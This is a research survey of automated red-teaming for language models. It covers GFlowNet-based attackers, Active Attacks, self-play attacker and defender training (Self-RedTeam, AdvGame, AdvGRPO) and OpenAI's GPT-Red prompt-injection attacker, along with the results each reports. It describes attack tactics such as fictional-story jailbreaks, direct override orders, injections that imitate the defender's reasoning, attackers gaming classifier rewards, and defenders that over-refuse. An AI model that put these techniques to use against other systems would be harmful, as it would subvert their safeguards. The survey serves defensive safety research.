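Comparing pairs doesn't solve the problem of noisy rewards and can make it worse. The target model samples its replies at random, so the same prompt can score differently each time. Suppose two attacks both have an average reward of 3, but one happens to score 3.3 and the other 2.7. The loss then trains the attacker to make the first 22% more likely than the second, even though they are equally good. Over many updates, errors like this can push the attacker towards whichever prompts happened to score high early on.

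Stable-GFlowNet ignores pairs whose log rewards are too close. With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps a pair only if one reward is at least about 1.65 times the other, so it would skip the pair with rewards 3.3 and 2.7 but keep A and B. The ideal solution stays the same as long as the remaining comparisons link all the prompts, directly or through other prompts.

Averaging or skipping pairs can't correct an error that the classifier makes consistently. Classifiers often give gibberish a toxicity score of 0.2 to 0.3, and an attacker that has found no real attack can end up generating gibberish for that score. The naturalness factor discourages gibberish but also keeps the attacker close to the reference model's usual prompts. Stable-GFlowNet replaces this factor with a pass-or-fail test of only the least likely tokens in each prompt, and removes the reward if those tokens are too improbable on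 average.

In the main test, each attacker wrote 1,024 prompts for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Kwon and colleagues grouped similar successful prompts and counted the groups. Stable-GFlowNet's prompts formed 134 groups, the earlier GFlowNet's formed 18, and PPO's formed three. Their success rates were similar, at 93%, 94% and 92%. Kwon and colleagues also tested the changes by adding them one at a time.

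| Training method | Groups of attacks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss, naturalness factor | 14 | not reported |
| Original loss, fluency test | 67 | 85.8% |
| Batch-average loss, fluency test | 106 | 91.4% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency test | 108 | 82.9% |
| Pairwise loss, fluency test, close pairs skipped | 121 | 92.2% |

The fluency test gives the largest relative gain, almost fivefold, even with the old loss. Removing Z adds about another 60%. This doesn't require pairs, since the batch-average loss, which compares each prompt with the average of its batch, does about as well.

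These two losses differ only by a factor of two, because the average squared difference over all pairs in a batch is twice the variance. But their success rates differ by 8.5 points, so gaps of that size can probably arise by chance between training runs. The 9.3-point gain from skipping close pairs may also be partly chance.

The comparison with the earlier GFlowNet may also be too favourable to the newer method. Kwon and colleagues say this baseline uses the trajectory balance loss and a replay buffer, but they do not mention the second phase that Lee and colleagues found important.

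### Active Attacks: removing the reward for old attacks

A GFlowNet can sample attacks in proportion to their reward only among those it has found, and once it has an easy source of reward, training does little to push it towards others. Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) trained a GFlowNet attacker against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct in *Active Attacks*, and every example they print from it asks how to find out where someone lives or is staying.

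Yun and colleagues keep the GFlowNet and change the target model during training:

1. Train the attacker against the current target model for a fixed number of steps, using a replay buffer.
2. Add each prompt that scores above a toxicity threshold to a permanent collection.
3. Have the target model write refusals to the collected prompts, and fine-tune it on these pairs.
4. Reset the attacker to its starting weights and empty the replay buffer, but keep the collection and the hardened target model.
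5. Repeat the process, then train a fresh attacker to imitate the prompts collected in all the rounds.

In the three-attack example, suppose safety tuning cuts A's reward from 6 to 0.1. The proportional shares change from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 2%, 73% and 24%. If the next round also cuts B's reward to 0.1, C's share rises to 83%. The attacker moves from easier attacks to harder ones because the easier ones now earn little reward, so it doesn't need a novelty bonus or an advance ranking of the attacks.

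Resetting the attacker removes its learned tendency to write the old attacks. The buffer must also be cleared, because its stored rewards come from an earlier version of the target model and would keep steering the attacker back to A. The permanent collection preserves the old attacks for training the final attacker and for later safety tuning. Without it, the final attacker would learn only from attacks that worked in the last round.

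The standard version runs five rounds of attack, with safety tuning between them, and diversity levelled off by the fifth. Yun and colleagues also added this loop to REINFORCE and to PPO with a novelty bonus, and both became stronger attackers.

Changing the target isn't always enough to keep attacks diverse. When Tava trained attackers against a target model that was also learning, their attacks still narrowed, though more slowly. Tava never reset the attacker, which may explain part of the difference, but the two projects also used different rewards and training algorithms.

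### The cross-attack test

An attacker's success rate on an unprotected model can't show whether it has found more weaknesses than another attacker, but a cross-attack test gives a better indication. Researchers harden one copy of the target model on the first attacker's prompts and another on the second's, then test each copy with the other attacker's prompts. If the first attacker covers everything the second does and more, its prompts will get through the copy hardened on the second's prompts, but the second's prompts won't get through the copy hardened on the first's.

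Yun and colleagues ran this test on four target models, with three training runs for each. Their GFlowNet baseline included the second phase.

| Target model | Active Attacks against GFlowNet's defence | GFlowNet against Active Attacks' defence |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.28% | 0.07% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.80% | 0.00% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 26.17% | 0.65% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.32% | 0.26% |
| Average | 28.14% | 0.24% |

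The ICML 2026 abstract of *Active Attacks* gives only the Qwen result and describes it as a more than 400-fold improvement, from 0.07% to 31.28%. The two figures are for different attackers facing different defences, so they aren't a before-and-after comparison. The ratio is also very unstable, because 0.07% is about two successes across three runs of 1,024 prompts each, and one more success would reduce the ratio by a third. The 31.28% is uncertain too, with a standard deviation of about 26 points across the runs.

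The direction of the result is much more reliable than its size, since all four models show the same large asymmetry. On the original Qwen model, prompts from Active Attacks succeeded less often than those from the GFlowNet (77% versus 91%). Active Attacks did better only after hardening, as one would expect if it had given up some easy successes for wider coverage.

The rounds of safety tuning add little computation. On the Qwen model, they took 1 hour and 18 minutes, or 5.76% of the 22 hours and 34 minutes spent on GFlowNet training. Safety tuning is fast because it doesn't require new attacks or scores from the classifier.

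Stable-GFlowNet shows a similar asymmetry on the same Qwen model. Its prompts succeeded 22.53% of the time against the defence built from GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet prompts succeeded 0.03% of the time against the defence built from Stable-GFlowNet attacks. These results don't show that Active Attacks is better than Stable-GFlowNet, because the two projects used different versions of the classifier and apparently different GFlowNet baselines, and neither tested them against each other. The two methods could also be combined, since Stable-GFlowNet changes how the attacker learns from rewards and Active Attacks changes the rewards.

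Prompts found by attacking a small model can also help protect larger ones. Yun and colleagues used 1,024 prompts from attacks on Qwen2.5-1.5B to tune nine other models, with up to 70 billion parameters. The tuned models resisted 97 to 99% of the test attacks, compared with 56 to nearly 100% after tuning on GFlowNet prompts. The test attacks were also made for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the result doesn't show whether the larger models could resist attacks designed for them.

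### What the classifier rewards

All these attackers learn what counts as harmful from a classifier, so they can learn to exploit its errors instead of getting harmful responses from the target model. This happened when Lee and colleagues replaced their usual classifier, Llama Guard, with an older hate-speech classifier. The attacker learned to write requests to harm invented groups of people. Llama-2-7B-Chat refused them, but the hate-speech classifier still scored the exchanges at 0.72 to 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them at 0.02 or less.

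Better classifiers reduce the problem. Kwon and colleagues trained their attacker with Llama Guard 3, then scored its prompts with Google's ShieldGemma classifier. The success rate was 93.6%, about the same as before, so the attacks did not depend on errors specific to Llama Guard 3. Two classifiers can still make the same mistakes, as the judges that filtered AmpleGCG's training data may have.

A classifier can also mislabel harmless prompts as attacks. The successful attacks that Yun and colleagues print include a question about the standard treatment for tetanus and a request for a plan to keep other people off one's own network. Llama Guard 2 put both in its specialized advice category. A model trained to refuse such prompts becomes less useful without becoming safer. Yun and colleagues tested the hardened Qwen model on six general benchmarks and found little change, but these benchmarks,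 like the MMLU check on AdvPrompter's defence, don't measure over-refusal.

Yun and colleagues also limited prompts to 20 tokens and replies to 30, so the classifier judged only an opening sentence or two. Several printed replies to questions about finding someone's address begin by suggesting public sources or asking the person directly. Success in this setting shows that the model started to answer, which is a much weaker result than getting detailed, dangerous instructions.

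### Small target models

The target models used for training in these projects had at most about 8 billion parameters, and most were easy to attack. Before hardening, GFlowNet prompts succeeded on 91 to 99% of attempts against the four models that Yun and colleagues used. Proportional sampling works well when many prompts earn a reward. On a strongly protected model, nearly every early attempt may score close to zero, leaving the attacker little to learn from. The drop to 11.6% on Gemma-2B in the first phase suggests that this problem begins well before the target reaches the level of a current frontier model.

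Transfer to larger models is only partly reassuring. Stable-GFlowNet's successful attacks on GPT-OSS-20B fell into 90 groups. Kwon and colleagues list the success rate as 0.51 in a column of percentages, but 0.51% of 1,024 prompts is about five, too few to form 90 groups, so the figure must mean 51%. That is a high rate for a newer model, but success is still defined by a classifier, and the attacks are single short prompts.

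### When varied wording looks like variety

Average embedding distance can be high even when prompts differ only superficially. Prompts about finding a neighbour's address, a friend's location and a tourist's hotel room use different words, so their embeddings may be fairly far apart, but they test nearly the same weakness. Failed attacks also raise the average. In one test by Lee and colleagues, prompts from PPO with a novelty bonus had an average distance of 0.85 and a success rate of zero.

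Yun and colleagues propose categorical distance, which uses the classifier's 11 hazard categories plus one for harmless prompts. It equals the chance that two randomly chosen prompts fall into different categories:

D = 1 − (q₁² + q₂² + … + q₁₂²)

where q₁ to q₁₂ are the shares of prompts in each category. An attacker that writes only about privacy scores 0 however much it varies the wording, and one that divides its prompts equally among six categories scores 0.83. But harmless prompts count as a category, so an attacker whose output is half privacy attacks and half harmless questions scores 0.5. The measure also can't distinguish two very different methods of attack within one category.

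Counting groups also has a weakness, because the count depends on the grouping method. Kwon and colleagues compared three methods on a single set of prompts from each attacker. With their usual method, Jailbreak-R1, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning on several target models, had 78 groups and the earlier GFlowNet had 15. With a method that looks for dense clusters, Jailbreak-R1 had 8 and the earlier GFlowNet had 18. Stable-GFlowNet came first under all three methods, with 81 to 107 groups.

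Stable-GFlowNet's lead is smaller when diversity is measured by the range of harms. Its prompts covered seven hazard categories, compared with four for the earlier GFlowNet and seven for Jailbreak-R1, and violent crime was the most common category for every attacker. Much of the sevenfold increase in groups therefore came from more varied attacks within a few kinds of harm. The cross-attack test doesn't require a definition of variety, but it measures coverage only relative to another attacker, so a weakness that both attackers miss doesn't affect the score.

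## Attackers and defenders trained together on open models

AdvPrompter's target model had one round of safety training, on prompts from an attacker that had already finished training. Active Attacks alternated attacker training and safety training over several rounds, holding the target model fixed while each new attacker trained. Three later projects, Self-RedTeam, AdvGame and AdvGRPO, update both models within a single training run. As in Active Attacks, the attacker has to keep looking for new attacks, and the defender trains on attacks aimed at its current weaknesses. The danger is that each model learns to handle the other's usual behavior and little else.

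### The two-player objective

The attacker writes a prompt x and the defender writes a reply y. Each side has its own reward:

attacker: maximize the average of R_A(x, y)

defender: maximize the average of R_D(x, y)

Both averages depend on both models, so updating one model changes the objective the other is trained on. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy. The game is zero-sum if R_A = −R_D, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses.

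*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) bases Self-RedTeam on a zero-sum game and proves that at equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. A harmful reply earns the defender −1 and a safe one earns at least 0. If some prompt drew a harmful reply at equilibrium, the attacker could send it every time and keep the defender's payoff at −1. The defender could then gain by refusing everything, which earns at least 0, so the pair would not be at equilibrium.

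Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Even at an equilibrium, the defender may not be useful. They assume that a plain refusal earns exactly 0, so a defender that refuses everything can be part of an equilibrium. Suppose the attacker always sends a request for which no reply earns more than 0. The defender can't do better than refuse, and the attacker can't push the reward of a defender that always refuses below 0.

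The proof also assumes that each prompt has one fixed reply, but language models usually sample their replies. If the defender's reply to a prompt is harmful one time in ten, earning −1, and otherwise earns 0.5, its average reward is 0.35. The defender can still behave this way at equilibrium, because the attacker has no reason to use that prompt if another one limits the defender's average reward to 0.

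### When the reward favours useless replies

Self-RedTeam trains with a more detailed reward than the one in the theorem. A classifier labels whether the attack is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The defender is rewarded for a harmless reply, and rewarded again for refusing a harmful request or not refusing a harmless one. If each part is worth one point and the classifier labels gibberish as neither harmful nor a refusal, the scores are as follows.

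| Request | Reply | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Gibberish | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Helpful answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Gibberish | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If all the requests were harmful, a defender that refused everything would get a perfect score. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, that defender averages 1 point, compared with 2 for one that tells them apart. Harmless requests therefore have to stay in training, but even then, a gibberish answer to a harmless request scores as well as a helpful one.

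Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) object to zero-sum rewards for a related reason in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. Three of the researchers behind their system, AdvGame, also worked on AdvPrompter. The AdvGame defender is meant to deflect harmful requests by offering safe information on a nearby subject, and to comply with harmless ones. A gibberish reply does neither, so in a zero-sum game an attacker could win just by confusing the defender. Judging by the table, this objection applies only partly to Self-RedTeam, where a gibberish reply is better for the attacker than a refusal but worse than a harmful answer.

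AdvGame gives the attacker its own goal rather than the negative of the defender's reward. The attacker gains when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one. It therefore has to make the defender mistake one kind of request for the other, and neither side gains anything from gibberish.

### Three designs

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, by Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), introduced AdvGRPO, which differs from the other two systems mainly in its training schedule and its treatment of harmless requests.

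| | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models trained | One model that plays both roles | Two models, updated together | Two models, updated in turns of 10 steps |
| Attacker's reward | Harmful answers, and refusals of harmless requests | Compliance with harmful requests, deflection of harmless ones | Relevant answers that are harmful or detailed, and prompts that keep to the request |
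| Defender's reward | Harmless replies, with refusals only of harmful requests | Deflection of harmful requests, compliance with harmless ones | Low attack scores, and relevant, detailed answers to harmless requests |
| Harmless requests | Half the starting requests; the attacker rewrites half of these to look suspicious | The attacker rewrites them to provoke deflection | Half the defender's examples, sent unchanged |

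Using one model as both attacker and defender saves memory because only one set of weights has to be trained. Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when asked is already unsafe as a defender.

In each step of AdvGame, the attacker writes two versions of a request, and a judge checks that both keep the request's meaning. The defender writes two replies to each version, and the judge picks the better one. The judge then compares the winning replies to decide which version was the better attack. Both models learn by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred text in each pair more likely relative to the other. Each model generates its texts using a moving average of its recent weights, which changes more smoothly than the latest weights.

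AdvGRPO uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same request and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that when the attacker and defender both start untrained, the defender dominates, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than finding strong ones. They therefore train the attacker alone first.

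In AdvGRPO, an irrelevant reply to a harmful request scores zero for the attacker and the maximum for the defender. The defender can therefore benefit from replying with gibberish, whereas a zero-sum version of AdvGame would reward the attacker for that reply. Bullwinkel and colleagues block one such shortcut by giving zero reward to replies that switch to a non-Latin script when the request is in English.

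### Robustness, ability and over-refusal

All three teams trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, as a defender. The table shows each team's own results before and after training. The first four rows give the success rates of fixed sets of jailbreak prompts. The next two give the share of harmless requests the model answered, so a drop means more over-refusal. The AdvGRPO results are for a defender trained against a 14-billion-parameter attacker.

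| Test | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | AdvGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 27.8% → 16.1% | 31.6% → 4.7% | 18.8% → 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 86.4% → 48.9% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 85.9% → 21.2% |
| DAN attacks | 39.0% → 22.2% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 39.3% → 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest attacks | 30.3% → 17.9% | 38.6% → 1.2% | 23.7% → 1.7% |
| XSTest, harmless | 94.8% → 96.0% | 82.4% → 81.2% | 95.6% → 93.6% |
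| WildJailbreak, harmless | 99.2% → 97.9% | 100.0% → 94.4% | 99.2% → 88.8% |
| MMLU exam | 71.7% → 71.9% | 71.8% → 71.8% | 73.5% → 73.3% |

The same untrained model has different scores in the two papers because the teams used different judges, so the changes in score are more informative than the final figures. Bullwinkel and colleagues report higher XSTest compliance for AdvGRPO than for AdvGame, but they copied AdvGame's score from its paper, where the untrained model scored only 82.4%. Both defenders lost two points or less from their own starting points.

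AdvGame reduces attack success the most on three of the four tests, and its HarmBench result equals AdvGRPO's. Its runs could take up to 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs (768 GPU-hours), whereas Self-RedTeam's typically took two to four hours on four H200s. Because of this difference in compute, the gap between their results doesn't show how much the non-zero-sum reward contributes.

MMLU scores barely moved, but scores on tests of conversation and instruction-following changed more. Training on game rewards alone cut Self-RedTeam's score on AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers with GPT-4o's, from 33.4% to 20.7%. This drop is consistent with a reward that gives no extra credit for a good answer. Liu and colleagues restored the score to 34.9% by mixing in ordinary training on the model's own earlier answers. Even then, the share of IFEval prompts on which the model followed every instruction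 fell from 74.3% to 68.4%. AdvGame's defender improved from 55.5% to 61.3% on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers.

Over-refusal was a bigger problem on Llama-3.1-8B. AdvGame's defender answered only 69.9% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests, down from 98.8%, and 42% of DAN attacks still succeeded against it. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to write harmless requests that looked convincingly harmful, so the defender got too little training on them. A version of AdvGame trained with GRPO cut the success rate of DAN attacks on Llama to 0.3%, but it answered only 45.6% of the harmless requests.

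Self-RedTeam's Llama defender answered 93.6% of the harmless requests, but a version trained without the extra conversation training or private reasoning before each reply answered only 52.8%. Including harmless requests in training evidently doesn't guarantee that the defender will keep answering them.

### What the learning attacker contributes

If the two-player argument is right, a defender trained against a learning attacker will be more robust than one trained against a fixed attacker. Paulus and colleagues tested this on Qwen by training their attacker only to use the right output format, without improving its attacks.

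| AdvGame defender | HarmBench attacks | WildJailbreak attacks | DAN attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Trained with a fixed attacker | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Trained with a learning attacker | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |

The fixed attacker accounted for more than 80% of the improvement on every test. It still wrote new prompts throughout training, so this isn't a comparison with a fixed list of attacks. Other design choices mattered more than the attacker's learning. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 30.8% of the time when the judge scored replies one at a time instead of in pairs, and 49.5% of the time without the moving average.

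Liu and colleagues compared Self-RedTeam with a defender trained on fixed attacks, giving both the extra conversation training. On Qwen2.5-7B, WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 48.9% of the time against the self-play model and 56.6% against the defender trained on fixed attacks. On HarmBench, the rates were almost equal, at 16.1% and 15.9%. The advantage on WildJailbreak was larger for the 14-billion-parameter model (37.2% against 50.5%). The starting requests used in training also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part than the test.

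A stronger attacker may also help. In single runs, 21.2% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded against AdvGRPO's defender after it trained with the 14-billion-parameter attacker, and 31.7% after it trained with a 7-billion-parameter one. In a separate test with three runs per version, skipping the attacker's initial training raised the average attack success rate from 21.8% to 32.1%, but the 32.1% average had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

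Self-RedTeam offers clearer evidence that a changing defender keeps attacks varied. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each attacker into 35 known tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time. In self-play, where the defender trained too, no tactic made up more than 29.8% of the attacks. Tava's experiments also found that attacks lost variety more slowly when the target was learning.

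### AdvGRPO's attackers against GPT-4.1

Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. The untrained models in the table received the same instructions for writing attacks. Single-message attackers sent one prompt per request, while conversational attackers could send up to five messages and read each reply before writing the next.

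| Attacker model | AdvBench, untrained | AdvBench, trained | HarmBench, untrained | HarmBench, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, single message | 15.8% | 72.5% | 29.0% | 69.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, conversation | 27.5% | 90.0% | 37.0% | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, single message | 23.3% | 79.1% | 33.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, conversation | 59.1% | 90.0% | 60.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, single message | 0.0% | 79.1% | 0.5% | 71.0% |

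Before training, the 14-billion-parameter model already succeeded on about 60% of requests in conversation, so training accounts for only about 31 points of its final success rate. The gain was largest for Qwen3.5-9B, which had usually refused to write attacks before training.

Removing a model's own refusals isn't enough to make it a good attacker. Several models with their safety training removed succeeded on only 3% to 26% of requests with a single message, and the best reached 55% in conversation. Training had to overcome the attackers' reluctance and also teach them how to exploit the target.

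The strongest conversational attacker also succeeded on 82% to 93% of requests against three smaller open models that it had not trained against. But the attackers became repetitive, and the single-message attacker almost always put the request inside the same kind of fictional story. A bonus for less predictable wording raised the average embedding distance only from 0.30 to 0.34 and cut the success rate by 10 percentage points. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this repetition may explain why their defender remained weak against DAN prompts, which use different methods.

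### An attacker for goals without an evaluator

A defender can learn only from failures that its training reward detects. Most of these systems use judges that check for harmful content, which may miss problems such as a coding assistant leaking data through a web link. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that takes its goal as a plain-language description, so it can pursue goals that had no evaluator during training.

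For each goal, a large language model writes specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a grading rubric. The attacker, based on Qwen3-8B, uses the examples and disguises to write an attack on a fixed target model, and a judge grades the target's reply with the rubric. The held-out goals come from garak, an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models. Garak's own detectors, which are used only during testing, determine whether an attack on these goals worked.

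The attacker's average success rate rose from 33.89% to 85% on its training goals and from 20.87% to 29.35% on the held-out goals. A version trained against a different target model reached 37.8% on the held-out goals, although it had done worse in validation on the training goals.

The drop from 85% to 29.35% doesn't measure generalization alone, because the two sets of goals have different evaluators. The gains over the untrained model are a fairer comparison. They were 51 points on the training goals and 8 to 17 points on the held-out ones, so some of the improvement carried over, but most did not. Part of the 51-point gain may come from learning to satisfy the rubrics.

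On some held-out goals, neither the trained nor the untrained attacker ever succeeded. Padmakumar and colleagues attribute this to their pipeline, which had altered the goals so much that the attacker pursued one goal while the detector checked for another. On other held-out goals, success peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker later specialized in its training goals. The researchers have not yet used the attacks to train a defender.

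### Attackers that adapt afterwards

The main objection to all three co-training designs is that the defender has learned to resist one particular attacker. Let S(A, D) be the success rate of attacker A against defender D. Training with a partner ends with a low S(A_partner, D), but the developer needs a low value for the best attacker that anyone could build once D is fixed:

max over A of S(A, D) ≥ S(A_partner, D)

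The two sides would be equal if the partner were the best possible attacker, but nothing in practice ensures that it is. Bullwinkel and colleagues stop training when the attacker's reward levels off, partly because training longer could overfit the defender to the attacker's narrow strategies.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to them. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had reported near-zero attack success rates for most of them.

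Paulus and colleagues used GCG, TAP and PAIR to run new searches against the fully trained Qwen defenders. PAIR, like TAP, has a language model revise readable prompts. The last column shows results for AdvGame's own attacker, which had ten attempts per request.

| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
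| AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |

AdvGame's robustness extends beyond the attacker it trained against, at least to other readable attacks. However, GCG succeeded against AdvGame more than twice as often as that attacker did, and about as often as it did against Self-RedTeam. AdvGame keeps its attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, so the defender never trains on gibberish suffixes like GCG's. Paulus and colleagues leave those to separate filters.

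Liu and colleagues also tested Self-RedTeam against attackers that were not part of its training. On Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR's success rate fell from 30.5% to 18.5%, and AutoDAN's from 55.5% to 33.6%. The success rate of X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, fell only from 88% to 80%, a difference of four requests in a test of 50. Self-RedTeam had trained the defender on single messages, not on attacks that build up over a conversation.

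AdvGRPO tested its defender only on fixed benchmarks, so its low attack success rates are the weakest evidence of the three on how a defender would perform against an attacker who adapts to it.

PAIR, TAP and GCG adapt to the defender on each request but don't learn from one request to the next. A harder test would be to freeze the finished defender and train a new attacker against it. None of the three co-training projects reports this test, but AdvPrompter does, after its single round of safety training. The co-trained defenders are also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to production models such as those GPT-Red helps train.

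## GPT-Red: a trained attacker in production safety training

OpenAI trained GPT-Red, an attacker model, to find prompt injections and then used it in the safety training of GPT-5.6, a commercial model from July 2026. Like the systems for open models, GPT-Red learns through self-play, but against many defenders instead of one. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. They used about as much compute as the company uses for reinforcement learning on a production model, and they know of no larger published safety training run.

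OpenAI had trained attackers before GPT-Red. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) covers both jailbreaks and prompt injections, and explains why injections are harder to automate. An injection can aim at anything the user didn't want, so no single judge can recognize every success. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) introduced an attacker that targets its browser agent. CyberScoop reported that this attacker could send a draft to a simulator, see how the agent would respond, and revise the draft. GPT-Red works in a similar way on a much wider range of tasks.

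### What the attacker can change

Wallace and colleagues built most of their scenarios from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills, such as searching the web, handling email and editing code. In each scenario, the attacker can edit one piece of outside material that the defender will read, such as a search result, the body of an email or a few downloaded files. It can't edit the user's own configuration files or change how a tool works. Its goal might be to make the defender send out simulated private data, run untrusted code or delete a folder.

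These limits stop the attacker from earning rewards in ways that no real attacker could use. An attacker that controlled the agent's tools would nearly always win, and the defender would learn little from losing. Programs and language-model judges therefore check every attack, for example to ensure that it is formatted like a normal tool response.

GPT-Red gets some information that an outsider would usually lack. It is typically given the user's latest message and the text it is about to replace. After a test, it is sometimes given a record of everything the defender did, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to its tokens. OpenAI can supply these probabilities because it owns the defenders.

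### The training loop

Each round of self-play has seven steps:

1. A program chooses a task and one of the defender models.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve.
3. The attacker tests drafts on the defender and submits a final version.
4. The checks run, and an invalid attack earns zero.
5. The final attack goes into the task, and the defender continues from that point.
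6. The program works out a reward for each side.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The defender's responses to drafts play no part in its own training. Only the final attack counts.

In the agent tasks, the attacker is rewarded if the defender carries out the planted goal, and the defender is rewarded if it ignores that goal and finishes the user's task. If the defender ignores the planted goal but fails the user's task, neither is rewarded. The attacker therefore gains nothing by merely confusing the defender, a strategy that AdvGame says zero-sum rewards encourage. A defender that stops working whenever something looks suspicious also gets no reward.

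Other scenarios cover direct prompt injections, in which a message in the chat tries to override instructions with higher priority, such as a developer's. These scenarios are usually zero-sum, and a program can often check whether the defender followed its instructions. For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. The checks reject jailbreaks that already contain the forbidden content and only ask for a translation or a similar change, because the reply would give the user nothing new.

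### Learning how to search

AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter write an attack directly from the request. GPT-Red runs a search for each new attack, so in Amos's terms it is only semi-amortized. Training teaches GPT-Red how to search, including which kinds of attack to try and how to revise one after a failure, but it still has to query the defender to find an attack that works.

GPT-Red can write and run programs from a command line, and it has a tool that inserts a draft attack into the task and runs the defender. In one published example, the defender had to classify messages by fixed rules. GPT-Red wrote a script that sent five versions of a misleading message five times each. Four versions worked every time and the fifth worked once, so GPT-Red submitted one of the four. In another example, it found a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing down the possibilities with each query. Guessing PINs one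 at a time would take about 5,000 attempts on average, while questions that each halve the possibilities need at most 14.

Searching this way helps even without training. Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker with a fixed number of queries succeeded more often when it could read each result before writing the next draft than when it wrote every draft independently. The gap tended to grow with the number of queries. In a separate test where GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 had the same tool, GPT-Red tended to make more queries, but it also succeeded more often after the same number of queries. That difference in success is the amortized part of its skill.

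Wallace and colleagues don't report how much compute training or a typical search used, so we don't know how many attacks GPT-Red must find before the queries it saves make up for its training. The number must be far higher than for AdvPrompter, which needed about 50 to 100. For example, if an untrained model needs 40 queries to find an attack, GPT-Red needs 10, and training used as much compute as 30 million queries, GPT-Red would have to find a million attacks.

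Training an attacker saves queries, and it may also produce attacks that a model without that training would never find. In one test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 tried to extract data from a coding agent running on GPT-5.4 mini, in ten scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. Each attacker made three separate runs and could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. If GPT-5.5 would never have solved the harder scenarios, more search could not have replaced the training.

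### Self-play against frozen attackers

Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments, using only direct injections, to test whether the attacker needs to learn during training. The attacker was an internal model without the usual refusals, and the defender was a small model from the GPT-5 series. They compared training the defender against a frozen attacker, a frozen attacker that could test its drafts, or an attacker that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and became the most robust.

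During self-play, the attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach and fell when the defender learned to resist that approach. Early attacks tended to be direct orders to ignore earlier instructions. More elaborate attacks appeared later, including text that imitates the defender's own reasoning. The defender may treat such text as a conclusion it has already reached.

The tests may favour self-play somewhat, because several of the benchmarks used to measure robustness contain attacks from earlier trained attackers. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the machine-written benchmarks resemble the attacks produced in self-play training more closely than human-written ones do. The result still agrees with those for AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, whose defenders mostly did better when trained against a learning attacker than against a fixed one.

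Training only the attacker produced a model that did well against the defender it trained on but worse against others, and that was more likely to settle on a few kinds of attack. Self-RedTeam's attacker narrowed in the same way when its defender stayed fixed. In self-play, later versions of the attacker generally also beat earlier defenders, which is evidence against severe forgetting.

### Why several defenders help

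Self-play with a single defender often led to mode collapse too, so Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against many defenders, including models that were robust to different kinds of attack. Suppose attack A works only on defender 1 and attack B only on defender 2. An attacker that always writes A earns a reward on half its tasks. An attacker that first tries A with the testing tool can find out which defender it faces, switch to B if A fails, and succeed on all of them.

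In an early run, the researchers trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer well, so the attacker had not just found one attack that worked on every defender.

Part of that drop could be luck. An attack that worked once by chance may fail on a second try even against the same model, so some failures on other models aren't evidence of specialization. The experiment also had no matching run with a single defender, so the evidence that several defenders prevent collapse comes from the preliminary runs, for which the researchers give no figures.

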